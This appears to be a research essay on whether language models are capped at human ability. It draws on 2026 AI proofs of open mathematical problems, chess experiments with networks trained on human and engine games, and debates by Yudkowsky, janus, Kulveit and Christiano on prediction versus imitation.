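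*How I'm thinking about GPT-N* faces the same difficulty with a different argument. It quotes the physicist David Deutsch on an imaginary oracle that can predict the result of any experiment but explains nothing. The oracle could predict that a spaceship would explode on takeoff, but couldn't design a better one. The author then concedes that you could ask a godlike oracle to predict how a human would write a manual for building a spaceship, and follow the manual. This works only if a human could write a correct one.

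The two claims predict different things:

| Task | If models only interpolate | If models only lack superhuman examples |
|---|---|---|
| Combine what many specialists have written | Possible | Possible |
| Find Galileo's pendulum rules in text that leaves them out | Impossible | Possible, since a person did it |
| Prove a theorem with known methods that nobody has put together | Perhaps possible | Impossible |
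| Prove a theorem that needs a new method | Impossible | Impossible |

The interpolation claim therefore sets the lower ceiling for science, since it rules out discoveries that people have already made. The missing-examples claim lets a model reach the best human work in every field and stops it there. (Some superhuman work was in the text already, such as the games of chess programs, so even that claim needs exceptions.)

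### One system with every specialty

Neither claim implies that GPT-N would be about as able as a person. A commenter in the autumn 2022 thread pointed out that a system that matched every specialist would already exceed any individual, even if it gained nothing from knowing all the fields at once and never generalised beyond them.

A model that could only recombine its training text would probably still have some advantage over individual human experts. Suppose that mathematics has 100 specialties, which form 4,950 pairs. A mathematician who has mastered three specialties covers three of those pairs. If a problem in one field needs a technique from another, someone who knows the technique may never hear of the problem. A system that knows all 100 fields could try every technique on every problem, using only ideas from its training text.

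"Only recombine" is a much weaker restriction than it sounds, and how weak depends on the size of the pieces being recombined. The restriction is severe if the pieces are sentences and paragraphs. If they are techniques and theorems, it still allows much of what human researchers do. If they are single steps of logic, it rules out nothing, because every proof is a sequence of steps that are valid on their own.

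### Theorems that nobody had proved

In 2026, AI systems began to prove theorems that no one had been able to prove. In May, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture in discrete geometry about distances between points. OpenAI described it as the first time AI had autonomously solved a prominent open problem central to a subfield of mathematics. On 8 September, the company published *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, with a proof that the equations for the motion of fluids can break down in finite time. The question had been open for roughly 90 years. The proof came with a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

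On 6 October OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems, which Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) reviewed in *On mass-produced math*. The papers fully solve 63% of the problems and solve special cases of another 27%, and 42% of the results came with a complete Lean proof. OpenAI has withdrawn three of the proofs and repaired 14. The model had tried about 4,000 problems, so it made progress on fewer than one in ten, though mathematicians had got stuck on these problems.

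Later that month, OpenAI announced a proof of the local smoothing conjecture in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. The conjecture, which dates from 1991, is roughly that waves can focus extremely sharply only for a very short time. Human mathematicians had proved the two-dimensional case in 2019. OpenAI's model proved the conjecture in every dimension, which also settles the Kakeya conjecture, about how little room it takes to turn a needle around.

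On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis working with the company's Claude models. *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (Pagel, 2026) reports that the formal proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean. The forum commenter had used this theorem four years earlier as an example of something beyond the humans in the training data.

djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, wrote in early December that AI systems had recently become superhuman at solving open problems in mathematics. Dozens of problems had fallen within a few months, some to AI systems alone and others to people with heavy help from AI. In mid-2025 the big news had still been that AI systems won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students.

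These results refute the claim that AI systems can't produce anything their training text has no examples of. The text contained no proof of the Riemann hypothesis or of local smoothing in every dimension, and systems built on language models helped produce both.

### Recombination or new methods

A proof can be new without containing a new method, so a new proof by an AI does not by itself refute the interpolation claim. Leech and colleagues count 78 counterexamples among the 372 problems in the October release, or 21%. The claim would be easier to defend if most of the results were counterexamples, because a program can sometimes find those by trying many cases.

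Some of the proofs do look like recombination on a large scale. Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) includes a reaction from the mathematician Roman Sauer, whose favourite trick is to replace a geometric space with a certain object from ergodic theory, the study of how systems behave in the long run. Sauer had used it in a paper with Sabine Braun, and Hannah Alpert had extended that work. OpenAI's solutions then used the trick on two problems that, in Sauer's words, "could not be farther apart". Sauer was stunned and found the solutions deeply creative, though Sauer says mathematicians also have only a few tricks that they use again and again.

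The October release also contained a partial result on the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis is that certain zeros of a function, which govern how the primes are spaced, all lie on the centre line of a vertical strip. Before October, mathematicians could exclude zeros only from a sliver of the strip that narrows as one goes up. The model excluded them from an eighth of the strip's width on each side. Leech and colleagues report that the paper describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible, which sounds like recombination, but it also proves a new sieve (a technique for counting primes and similar numbers).

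Other proofs departed from the usual approach. The model proved that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions. Mathematicians had known since 1970 that no algorithm can do this for whole numbers, but nobody had found a way to define whole numbers in the language of fractions that would extend the result. The model's 62-page proof does not need such a definition and relies on two other new results from the same release. For local smoothing, the key was a newly constructed auxiliary equation, according to a Chinese news report by 杨 (2026), *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题*.

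There is also some evidence of outright copying. *On OpenAI's sloppiness in citations* claims that a passage in one OpenAI proof closely resembles a section of a ten-year-old paper that the proof doesn't cite, and argues that the older paper must have been in the training data. If that's right, the model reused existing mathematics without credit, though the theorem it proved could still be new.

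A new sieve and a new auxiliary equation are hard to reconcile with the idea that networks can only fill gaps between examples, unless the gaps can be so wide that the idea rules out little. Byrnes's version has held up better, because the new objects are mostly of familiar kinds and it's not obvious how to count the steps between them and the concepts in the training text. The newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge reported that Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, said in August 2026 that the company's Astra model wasn't "building new branches of mathematics, or posing interesting new conjectures". The larger results came later, from September to November, but they also answer questions that people had asked. A new theory that changes which questions mathematicians ask would be better evidence against Byrnes, as would a new law of physics, the subject of the pendulum example.

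### What is public about the training

The claims of 2022 were about GPT-N, a base model. The systems of 2026 are language models with further training, and their developers have published little about that training. OpenAI said the model behind the May result was a general-purpose reasoning model that it had not trained specifically for mathematics. *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, which OpenAI published with the October release, gives the average computing power per result (about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro) and points to ten summaries of the model's reasoning, but it does not describe how the company trained the model.

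Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had worked with Alpöge on problems related to Navier–Stokes for almost a year, and had put all their drafts into Codex, by then the name of an OpenAI coding assistant. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, quotes Buckmaster's account of asking OpenAI whether its model had trained on those sessions or had access to them. OpenAI replied that the model did not look up user data, but gave no answer when Buckmaster asked again about training. The answer matters for the training-data version of the claim, because nobody can say how much a model added to its training text without knowing what that text contained.

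Reasoning models work through a problem at length before they answer, and companies generally use reinforcement learning to teach them to do this well. OpenAI has said it trained two earlier reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, to reason about when and how to use tools. This training goes beyond next-token prediction on human text, and the 2026 models presumably had at least as much additional training.

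Reinforcement learning rewards results, so it can make a successful output more likely even if no human ever wrote it. A new proof from a language model trained this way refutes the claim that language models in general have a ceiling, but it does not show what prediction alone would have achieved.

*How I'm thinking about GPT-N* had allowed for this possibility. It mentions the AI researcher Connor Leahy's argument that a large enough transformer could serve as a model of the world for an otherwise simple reinforcement learning agent, which could then quickly learn to do dangerous things. The author called this a very important point and was more worried about such an agent than about a scaled-up GPT-3 on its own.

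It is also hard to tell which abilities a model learned from text and which it learned in later training. Suppose a base model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of writing a correct proof. Hardly anyone who tried it would notice that it could. But if it made a thousand attempts and a program such as Lean checked each one, it would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Reinforcement learning could then make the successful approach routine. In this case the ability came from predicting text, and the later training only made it reliable. If the chance were one in a trillion, it would be fairer to credit the later training.

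To test the claim properly, researchers would need to train a base model at 2026 scale, without reinforcement learning at any stage, and try it on open problems. They would also have to exclude text written by newer models from the training data, since some of it comes from systems trained with reinforcement learning. The missing-examples claim will be harder still to test on future models, because OpenAI has put its October proofs online, where the next model can train on them.

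## Chess as a test of the ceiling

Researchers have used chess to run smaller versions of an experiment nobody has done, which is to train a base model at 2026 scale and test it on open problems. Chess players have numerical ratings, more than a billion of their games are online, and the best programs have been stronger than any human for about two decades. Researchers can therefore train a model on games by players of a known strength and measure how well it plays.

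In his October 2022 interview on Clearer Thinking, Ilya Sutskever used chess as an example of a possible gap in the GPT models' abilities. He expected the models to go extremely far. But he thought that if OpenAI only kept adding data and computing power, the resulting GPT would probably not beat the world champion unless someone happened to have put a large amount of excellent chess data online. He added that the argument would break down if other modifications were allowed, and credited it to a recent blog post that he didn't name.

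That same autumn, *Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?* suggested where such data might come from. Suppose the internet contains many games that Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, played against itself. Even if a person uploaded them, a superhuman player chose the moves, so a model that could play like Stockfish would predict this text better than one that played like a person. To use this ability, a user could write that a game between two Stockfish engines follows, list the moves so far and play whatever the model predicts next. The post claims only that human authorship of the internet doesn't rule this out. GPT-N might still not learn to do it, since its design might not be able to contain a good chess engine.

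Sutskever agrees with the post that how well a text predictor plays chess depends on the chess in its training text. Engine games exist online, but learning from them would barely lower a model's overall loss. To use invented numbers, if they made up one token in 100,000, and playing like Stockfish lowered the loss on each of those tokens by 0.5, the overall loss would fall by 0.000005. A model would probably learn many other things first.

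### What a rating means

Under the Elo system, a player rated d points above an opponent should score this share of the points, with a draw counting as half:

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A player rated 200 points above an opponent has an expected score of 76%, and a player rated 400 points above has an expected score of 91%. Lichess, the free website that supplied most of the games in these experiments, uses a related system. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) gives the site's mean rating as 1525, with 5% of players below 1000 and 10% above 2000. Engines are rated on separate lists, and *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives Stockfish's rating on one of them as 3652.

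A rating has a clear meaning only among players who face the same opponents. *Mixture of Masters* (2026) surveyed 13 papers on chess language models and found that only five estimated a rating. It warns that those ratings can't be fairly compared with each other or with ratings on Lichess. A 50-point difference between two studies therefore means very little, though a difference of several hundred points is probably meaningful.

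### How a model can beat everyone it learned from

Suppose that in some position each player in the training data finds the best move 60% of the time and otherwise plays one of four worse moves, each 10% of the time. A perfect predictor assigns these probabilities to the five moves. At a temperature of 1, it plays the best move 60% of the time, as the players do. At 0.5 it plays the best move 90% of the time, and close to zero it plays it every time, which none of the players can do. Picking the most likely move works like taking a vote, because the players agree on the best move while their mistakes are spread across four others.

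The vote fails if most players make the same mistake. Suppose in another position 60% fall for a tempting capture and only 30% find the best move. The model is then right 30% of the time at a temperature of 1 and never right at a temperature close to zero. The same thing happened with the broken mirror question in TruthfulQA, where the largest GPT-3 gave the popular wrong answer at temperature zero. In chess, a model that always plays the most likely move would still be right more often than its sources as long as traps like this made up less than 57% of positions. But it would fall into every trap, and a single mistake can lose a game.

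Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, worked out the conditions mathematically. They use "transcendence" for cases where a model scores higher than the best of the experts it learned from. At a temperature of 1 this can't happen in their setting. The model's probabilities are the average of the experts' probabilities, so its expected score R is the average of their scores:

R(model) = (1/k) × Σ R(expertᵢ) ≤ the highest R(expertᵢ)

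Here k is the number of experts. At low temperatures, the model can beat the best expert if and only if always choosing the most likely move would beat that expert.

The experts don't need to be good at every part of the game. Suppose one player always finds the best move in openings, another in middlegames and a third in endgames, and each picks at random among five moves, including the best one, elsewhere. If the three kinds of position are equally common, each player is right 47% of the time. In any given position, though, the best move has a 47% probability across the three players, and each of the other four moves has only 13%. The model can therefore play perfectly by choosing the most likely move.

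The result for a temperature of 1 assumes that every expert is equally likely to have supplied the move in any position, but people online mostly write about what they know. Zhang and colleagues note that without this assumption, a model might outperform its best source even at a temperature of 1, because it could give more weight to sources likely to know the answer.

### Networks that imitate human players

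A commenter under *Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?* had described the same effect in 2022 and cited Maia as evidence. Maia is a family of nine neural networks that McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg built to play like people. Each network learned from 12 million Lichess games between players in one band of ratings, from 1100–1199 up to 1900–1999. It uses the position and each side's last six moves to predict the most likely move, which it plays without looking ahead. The networks matched up to 53% of human moves, compared with at most 46% for the ordinary engines in the study. Maia had enough games to learn from, since Leela, an engine with a similar network, can go from random moves to a superhuman rating of 3000 in 12 million games against itself.

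Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues wrote in a Lichess guest post, *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine*, that each Maia plays above the level of its training games. They compared Maia 1100 to a committee of 1100-rated players whose individual mistakes tend to average out.

Maia's ratings support this claim for the weakest network but not for the strongest. Klein's *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022) gives Maia 1100 a blitz rating of 1487, and by 2024 Lichess rated it 1510 at slower "rapid" games, roughly 350 points above the players it had learned from. Maia 1900 had a rapid rating of only 1751 on Lichess, about 200 points below its sources. The two networks were therefore about 240 points apart, although their training games were 800 points apart. These ratings depend on who chooses to play against bots, and opponents can reuse a winning line against a program that always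 answers the same way, but both networks had these problems and only Maia 1900 fell short of its sources.

Jacob, Wu and colleagues reported the same pattern in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021). The strongest Maia fell hundreds of rating points short of the players it imitated, except in "bullet" games, where players have very little time to plan and rely more on intuition. This suggests the network had picked up the players' intuition but couldn't calculate ahead as they did.

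To test this, Jacob and colleagues added search, in which a program tries out possible moves and replies before choosing. Maia suggested which moves to try and judged the resulting positions, so everything the search relied on came from human games. A setting controlled how closely the program kept to Maia's suggestions. With 50 rounds of search per move, Maia 1900 predicted 54.3% of the moves of players at its own level, up from 53.2%. Maia 1100 improved by only 0.2 points, as one would expect if stronger players look further ahead. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg had found that search made predictions worse, but here it improved them when the program kept close enough to Maia's suggestions.

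Search made the networks stronger as well. In tests on chess and Go, networks using some search settings won more than 90% of games against the same network without search, and also predicted human moves better. Jacob and colleagues didn't test the programs against people. A commenter in the autumn 2022 thread cited their study as evidence that good chess data isn't enough for human-level play without something like reinforcement learning. But the study added search to Maia, with no further training.

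Maia 1100 learned from players at one level and plays well above them, which counts against the average-author version of the ceiling but not the training-data version, because the good moves were already in the games. Maia 1900 shows that a predictor can also perform worse than the people it learned from, if those people do a lot of thinking that a single pass through the network can't reproduce.

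Maia-3, a newer network, also plays too strongly when it imitates weak players, according to *Spending 10 months building the most human-like chess bot* (Marcus, 2026). Marcus was introducing a rival bot, but the finding fits the earlier ratings. Marcus also explains why a bot can predict moves well without playing well. If it gives 95% of its probability to the right move and 5% to strange blunders, and samples moves in proportion to those probabilities, it will blunder about twice in a 40-move game.

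### Beating the best player in the data

Maia 1100 beat the typical player in its training games. Zhang and colleagues asked whether a model could beat the best player in its training games. They trained three transformers with 50 million parameters each, named ChessFormer, on 2023 Lichess games by players rated up to 1000, 1300 and 1500 respectively. The models read game records one character at a time and never received the rules, a picture of the board or the players' ratings. Each model played 100 games against each of three weakened levels of Stockfish, and lost a game if it failed to produce a legal move in five tries.

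At a temperature of 0.001, the first model reached a rating of about 1450 and the second about 1500, well above the rating of any player in their training data. The third did not surpass its limit of 1500. At a temperature of 1, no model outperformed the players in its training data, as the theorem predicts.

The improvement came mostly from a small number of positions. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the first model's estimated chance of winning by about 2 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 in some positions. The model also played Stockfish's first choice 30% of the time instead of 23%. One would expect this if weak players mostly play reasonable moves and lose through occasional blunders.

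Zhang and colleagues attribute the third model's failure to a lack of variety. In positions that occurred often, players' choices became less varied as the rating limit rose. They suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but that a 1500-rated player does not resemble a 2000-rated player in this way. The mistakes of 1500-rated players may be the shared kind from the earlier example, which voting can't remove.

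Another possible explanation is that a network of that size can't play much better than 1500 without search, since the first two models levelled off near that rating despite their different limits. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations. Other networks have since done better. *CHSM8* (2026) describes one that learned from stronger players' games and rates about 1890 against Stockfish without searching.

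ChessFormer is good evidence against the bare argument's step from matching human text to performing as humans do. Prompting alone can raise a model only to the level of the best authors in its training data, but sampling at a low temperature took two of the ChessFormer models past the best players in theirs. Zhang and colleagues write that they have shown only that errors can be removed, and offer no evidence that a model can find solutions that a human expert could not.

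### Learning from an engine

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, replaced the human teacher with Stockfish. They took 10 million Lichess games and had Stockfish estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in every position, spending 50 milliseconds on each. They then trained a transformer with 270 million parameters to predict the resulting 15.3 billion estimates. To play, the program uses the network to estimate the chance of winning after each legal move and picks the move with the highest estimate, without trying out replies.

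The program reached a Lichess blitz rating of 2895 against people, which is grandmaster level. Against other bots it reached only 2299, while Stockfish reached 2713 with the same time limit it had as the program's teacher. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that the ratings of people and bots may not be on the same scale, that bots punish small tactical mistakes more severely, and that people resign lost games while bots play on. Playing on can help a bot because the program sometimes failed to finish off a won game. To prevent this, the program consulted Stockfish when it rated all five of its best moves as almost certain to win.

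Memorization can't explain these results. The network solved 95% of the test puzzles, though fewer than 2% of their starting positions were in the training data. This counts against the form of the training-data version that says networks can only look up and blend examples they have seen. But the program did not surpass its teacher, and Ruoss and colleagues think this kind of training is unlikely to produce a model much stronger than its teacher. Their result is consistent with a ceiling at the level of the data, but here the data came from a superhuman player.

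The experiment also removes some of the doubt in *Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?* about whether a transformer can contain a strong chess engine. But GPT-N would have much less to learn from, because an ordinary game record shows only the move that someone played, while this network learned from Stockfish's scores for every legal move.

A smaller experiment came closer to the post's scenario. A developer posting as karvonenadam trained a language model entirely on Stockfish's games and found that it played 100 to 200 points better than one trained on human games. That gap may overstate the benefit, because the test opponent was also Stockfish and some of the training games were against a program that moved at random. Engine games seem to help, but far less than one would expect from the engine's strength. The game records leave out the thousands of positions Stockfish examined before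 each move, and a model that predicts the move in one pass has to make up for that missing search.

### General language models at the board

People were playing chess against text predictors before GPT-3. *A Very Unlikely Chess Game* (2020) describes a match between the blogger Scott Alexander and a version of GPT-2 trained on game records. A commenter who had also played it thought it kept up by memorizing common openings. Gwern suggested that Alexander had done better than expected because he played so badly that the game reached positions unlike those in GPT-2's training data.

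In 2023, people found that GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, an OpenAI model for writing English text, could play chess at roughly the level of a skilled human. Nicholas Carlini, a casual player, lost to it, and Ruoss and colleagues measured its rating at 1755 against bots on Lichess. GPT-4 couldn't finish a game against Carlini without making illegal moves, even though OpenAI had included a filtered set of chess games in its training data, as karvonenadam pointed out. OpenAI had trained GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct to follow instructions but not, as far as anyone has reported, to win at chess, so it's probably the best available evidence of what general text prediction can do.

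A rating of 1755 is above the Lichess average, which is weak evidence against the average-author version of the argument. But people are more likely to publish and discuss strong players' games, so the typical player in the model's training text may well have been rated above 1755.

Later ratings come mainly from Game Arena, a project in which Google and its subsidiary Kaggle have language models play each other. Chessdom, a chess news site, reported the results for August 2025, when the models played from text alone, without tools. The February 2026 figures are from *Game Arena* (2026) and the November figures from *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (2026).

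| Date | Model | Rating | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | o3 | 1686 | Estimated human rating |
| August 2025 | Grok 4 | 1395 | Estimated human rating |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 1325 | Ten models against each other |
| February 2026 | Grok 4 | 773 | Ten models against each other |
| November 2026 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 1648 | 39 models, weakest set to 0 |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 1437 | 39 models, weakest set to 0 |
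| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 1315 | 39 models, weakest set to 0 |

Grok 4's two ratings show that ratings on different scales are barely comparable. Within the November list, Gemini 4 Carbon's lead over Claude Fable 5.2 gives it an expected score of 87% against that model. Gemini 4 Carbon used about 16,000 tokens per move, seven times as many as Claude Fable 5.2. In February, the models differed mainly after the opening, when memorized moves run out.

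*Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (2026) provides the best evidence for comparing language models with people, because it used opponents of known strength on the Lichess scale. It introduced Queen, a language model that reasons about the position in words, and rated it 2697 after 32 games. OpenAI's Sol model was more than 600 points behind and Google's Gemini more than 450, so their ratings were below about 2100 and 2250. If their ratings were close to those limits, they were better than nine in ten Lichess players but much weaker than a grandmaster.

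As recently as April 2026, *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* reported no known language model that had reached competition level by reasoning in words. Queen's rating rose from 1782 to 2697 over seven rounds of training on the results of search with the chess engine Leela. Its strength therefore came from an engine, as did that of the network Ruoss and colleagues trained. *CHSM8* rated Queen at 2354 on a different scale, still far above the networks trained on human games in the same tests.

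Sutskever's prediction has held up so far. None of the general models in these tests is close to the world champion, even though their developers have added reinforcement learning, which Sutskever's thought experiment excluded. A model with access to a computer could run Stockfish, but that wouldn't test what it had learned from text.

### From chess to open-ended work

Sutskever also said in the interview that people once expected a machine that could play chess to do all kinds of other amazing things, and that chess turned out to be quite narrow. Weak chess play has also turned out to be poor evidence of a model's limits in other areas, including mathematics. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI's and Anthropic's models were helping to prove famous theorems while the companies' public models played chess far below grandmaster level.

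Averaging out errors should also work for any task where people know the right step but sometimes slip. Someone with a 1% chance of a mistake at each step has only a 37% chance of getting through 100 steps without one. A model with the same knowledge that never slipped would succeed every time, so it could be much more reliable than any of its sources without any new ideas. Zhang and colleagues found some support for this outside chess when lower temperatures improved several language models' answers to questions about Wikipedia articles.

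Votes are harder to count in ordinary writing, because people can express one answer in many ways. Suppose 55% of writers give the right answer, split equally among three first words, while the other 45% give the wrong answer and all start with the same word. Each right first word has a probability of about 18%, so a model that always takes the most likely token will start on the wrong answer. For an unsolved research question, the text may contain no right answers to count.

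Learning from a superhuman teacher is even harder to reproduce outside chess. Ruoss and colleagues used Stockfish to grade 15 billion moves, but no program can grade medical advice or historical arguments nearly as reliably. In mathematics, a proof checker such as Lean can verify whether a model's attempts are correct, but it can't provide a better one.

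## The claim that modelling the writer is all that prediction requires

The modelling-the-writer version of the imitation ceiling argument is about the training task, so it would apply to any network and is hard to refute with a chess result. It holds that because people wrote the text, a model containing a perfect copy of each writer would predict it as well as the task requires. Training would then have nothing left to reward, and a bigger network or more text would not raise the ceiling.

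This claim is compatible with much of what other versions of the argument rule out. The model's copies of writers would include experts, and a copy of a mathematician could prove something new. The model could also work faster than any person. The claim is only that skills beyond those of the writers would not help the model predict text, so training would not select for them.

### A human poster and some wasted space

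This version of the claim emerged in the comments on the LessWrong post about average internet users. A commenter had argued that GPT-N, in the limit, would model the entire Earth that created the internet, and that long before then it would invent new ways of psychoanalysing people to predict their writing. The post's author replied that somewhere between GPT-1 and GPT-N there might be a network that predicts human text perfectly but stops far short of modelling the Earth. Such a network would basically be a human internet poster, and more training would produce the same network with a lot of wasted space. The author wasn't sure that this was right.

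*Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?* states the argument more carefully before rejecting it. GPT-N might predict text in many ways, and one that would work is to model the humans who write it. The post compares this to swatting a fly with a sledgehammer, since predicting most next words doesn't require simulating a whole person. If even this excessive method needs only human ability, training seems to require nothing beyond it.

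Besides theorems that nobody can prove, the post gives the example of the next pandemic virus's genome. Nobody knows this genome, so it won't appear in the training text and GPT-N doesn't need it to predict that text.

### Why a copy of the writer is not enough

The LessWrong writer orthonormal objected as early as July 2020 that imitating human patterns may take more cognitive power than producing them. The AI alignment pioneer Eliezer Yudkowsky gave the clearest example in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023). He wrote that the internet probably contains a list in which each line gives the product of two primes, followed by the primes themselves.

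Suppose a writer picks the primes 101 and 103, multiplies them and writes "10403, 101, 103", with the smaller prime first. The writer needed one multiplication, but a model that has read only "10403" has to factor it to predict the second number well.

The smaller factor can't be larger than the square root of 10,403, which is just under 102, and there are 26 primes up to that point. A model that can use this limit but can't factor might divide its probability equally among them. Its loss on the second number is then ln 26, or 3.26, if the number is a single token. The product ends in 3, which rules out 2 and 5, and its digits add up to 8, which rules out 3. These simple checks leave 23 candidates and lower the loss slightly, to 3.14. To get the loss close to zero, the model has to compute that only 101 divides 10,403. The last number on the line is then easy to predict, since 10,403 divided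 by 101 is 103. If the writer had put the two primes first, the model would only have had to multiply them.

A person could also factor 10,403 in a few minutes, but factoring quickly becomes much harder than multiplying as the numbers grow. Multiplying two ten-digit primes by hand takes 100 single-digit multiplications plus some addition. Factoring the result by trying one prime after another could take more than 400 million divisions. Better methods exist, but factoring large numbers is still so much harder than multiplying them that widely used encryption has relied on the difference.

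A perfect copy of the writer does not solve this problem. Left to itself, the copy would choose two primes of its own, and their product would almost never be 10,403. The model could run the copy over and over until it happened to write 10,403, then check which primes it had picked. If the writer chooses at random from the 1,229 primes below 10,000, there are about 755,000 possible pairs, so this would take about 755,000 runs on average. In symbols,

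p(primes | product) ∝ p(primes) × p(product | primes)

The copy supplies both terms on the right, because it picks each prime as often as the writer does and multiplies them in the same way. Prediction still requires finding the one pair of primes for which the second term is not zero. The writer never had to find that pair, because the writer knew the primes before multiplying them.

Yudkowsky's other example uses a hash function, which scrambles a text into a short code and is designed so that nobody can recover the text from the code. Anyone with the right program can make a list of codes, each followed by its original text, but predicting the texts from the codes would mean breaking the function.

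The plateau argument therefore fails at the step from copying to predicting. A network with only the writer's abilities would still have a high loss on these lists, and a network that could factor would have a lower loss.

### Replies from the autumn of 2022

Other replies pointed out that much of the information in human writing does not originate with people. In September 2022 janus published *Simulators*, an essay that compares GPT to a set of physical laws, which can run any number of characters and scenes without being any of them. A model that predicts the year in a timestamp, for example, is predicting a fact about the world rather than a person's decision. For this reason, janus argued that what a model can learn is limited by the structure behind the whole dataset, not by the ability of its most capable author.

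The essay's main evidence is the Decision Transformer, a model that predicts actions from records of past behaviour. According to janus, it matched the best methods of its kind despite training on random behaviour. An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a robot wanders around a building, and each record is labelled with the length of the trip. In one record, the robot goes straight from the entrance to the stairs and then gets lost. In another, it gets lost before reaching the stairs and then goes straight to the exit. Given a label for a very short trip from the entrance, a model might join the two direct halves into a route that no record contains.

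The labels let a user ask for a better result than usual, but most text has nothing like them. Tom Shlomi pointed out in a comment on Yudkowsky's post in April 2023 that some text does, because writers often give an outcome before the events that led to it. If chess records name the winner at the top, a user could write that White wins and ask for the moves, and a good enough predictor could play superhuman chess. Shlomi also imagined texts that list the outputs of electronic circuits before the inputs. A perfect predictor of those could solve any puzzle whose answers are quick to check. Shlomi thought GPT-9 would almost certainly not manage this, but because of the limits of networks and training methods, since the loss would reward it.

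*Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?* gives a similar reply. It argues that to model the text perfectly, GPT-N must model the whole process that generates it, including everything the writers interact with. In the post's words, "humans are just the bits of the universe that touch the keyboard". The comments mention games between chess engines, stock prices and the results sections of scientific papers as examples. One commenter wrote that people wouldn't need to run experiments if they could predict the results.

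This reply works better for the theorems than for the virus. The training text contains many theorems followed by proofs that took mathematicians years to find. A model that could find proofs quickly would have a lower loss on these, and it might also be able to prove a theorem that nobody had proved. The training text also contains the genomes of earlier viruses, and a model that had learned how viruses evolve would predict those better. A model with no knowledge of genomes would have a loss of ln 4, or 1.39, per letter, because there are four possible letters, while a model that gave the right letter a probability of 90% every time would have a loss of 0.11. But chance plays a part in which virus infects people next, so even a model with superhuman skill in biology might not be able to predict that virus's genome.

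In Ilya Sutskever's example from Clearer Thinking that October, the reader of a mystery novel likewise has to work out what the novelist already knew. If there are eight suspects, a model that gives each the same probability has a loss of 2.08 on the culprit's name, and one that has narrowed them to two equally likely ones has a loss of 0.69. But Sutskever said that people who pay close attention can often guess the culprit too. The novel is therefore a weaker example than the list of primes, unless the clues are too hard for any reader to solve the case.

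DragonGod (2023), in *The Limit of Language Models*, went further than any of these. The post, from 6 January 2023, builds on *Simulators* and lists more kinds of text that record the world directly, such as log files, databases and measurement results. DragonGod takes the sum of humanity's recorded knowledge as a lower bound on what a model can learn in the limit, and calls the idea that the most capable writer sets a ceiling "completely laughable". DragonGod also argues that modelling is transitive, so GPT-3 models the world because it models language, which in turn models the world.

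The transitive argument is weaker than the argument from log files, because language describes the world with errors and omissions. A model could learn the errors too, as the larger GPT-3 models did with the broken mirror in TruthfulQA. DragonGod allows for part of this. Several possible worlds might have produced the same text, and a model may be unable to learn about things that left no trace in the text. People also know how to do many things they have never written down.

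### Later objections to Yudkowsky's essay

Yudkowsky published the essay on 8 April 2023, after GPT-4 was released. In the comments, a user called BabyBeluga reported hearing the imitation argument from skilled engineers at Google. The engineers had said that even huge networks must stop at human level because the internet is at human level, but they reportedly changed their minds when they heard the hash example.

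The essay draws a stronger conclusion than the one that changed the engineers' minds. Yudkowsky calls it a "naked mathematical truth" that the prediction task is harder than being an actual human, and infers that GPTs are unlikely to think as people do. Besides the examples of primes and hashes, the essay argues that GPTs learn to predict human error, and that someone who knows which mistakes you are about to make is less error-prone than you are. If an actress plays you and makes all your mistakes on purpose, you can't judge her own ability from the performance.

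The AI researcher Jan Kulveit agreed that the prediction task doesn't stop at human level, but thought parts of the reasoning were wrong, including this claim. Kulveit separated systematic mistakes from random ones. If a pupil always forgets to carry when adding, the simplest way to predict the answers is to add without carrying, which takes no more skill than the pupil has. If the pupil makes a random slip in one sum out of 20, the best a predictor can do is assign a 95% probability to the correct answer. Greater intelligence would hardly help in either case.

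Kulveit also objected to the comparison with being human. Among other things, the brain predicts its next sensory input, and that task has no upper limit either. The later essay *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* makes the same comparison and describes a neuroscientific theory that the brain organises itself by making such predictions. If both tasks are unlimited, it makes little sense to call one of them harder. Kulveit thought it more useful to ask how a system with limited resources would spend them. People would like to predict winning lottery numbers, for example, but we can learn very little from this about what they can do.

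Paul Christiano, another AI researcher, also expected a text predictor to become much smarter than a human in the limit, but doubted that the difficulty of the task meant much for models far from that limit. Christiano imagined a game of rock paper scissors in which you see your opponent's move in advance, but in encrypted form. Perfect play requires breaking the encryption, so in one sense the game is harder than proving Fermat's Last Theorem. Yet a program can win a third of the time by playing at random, which is unimpressive. Christiano thought that reaching GPT-4's loss was probably much easier than matching humans at the things they do.

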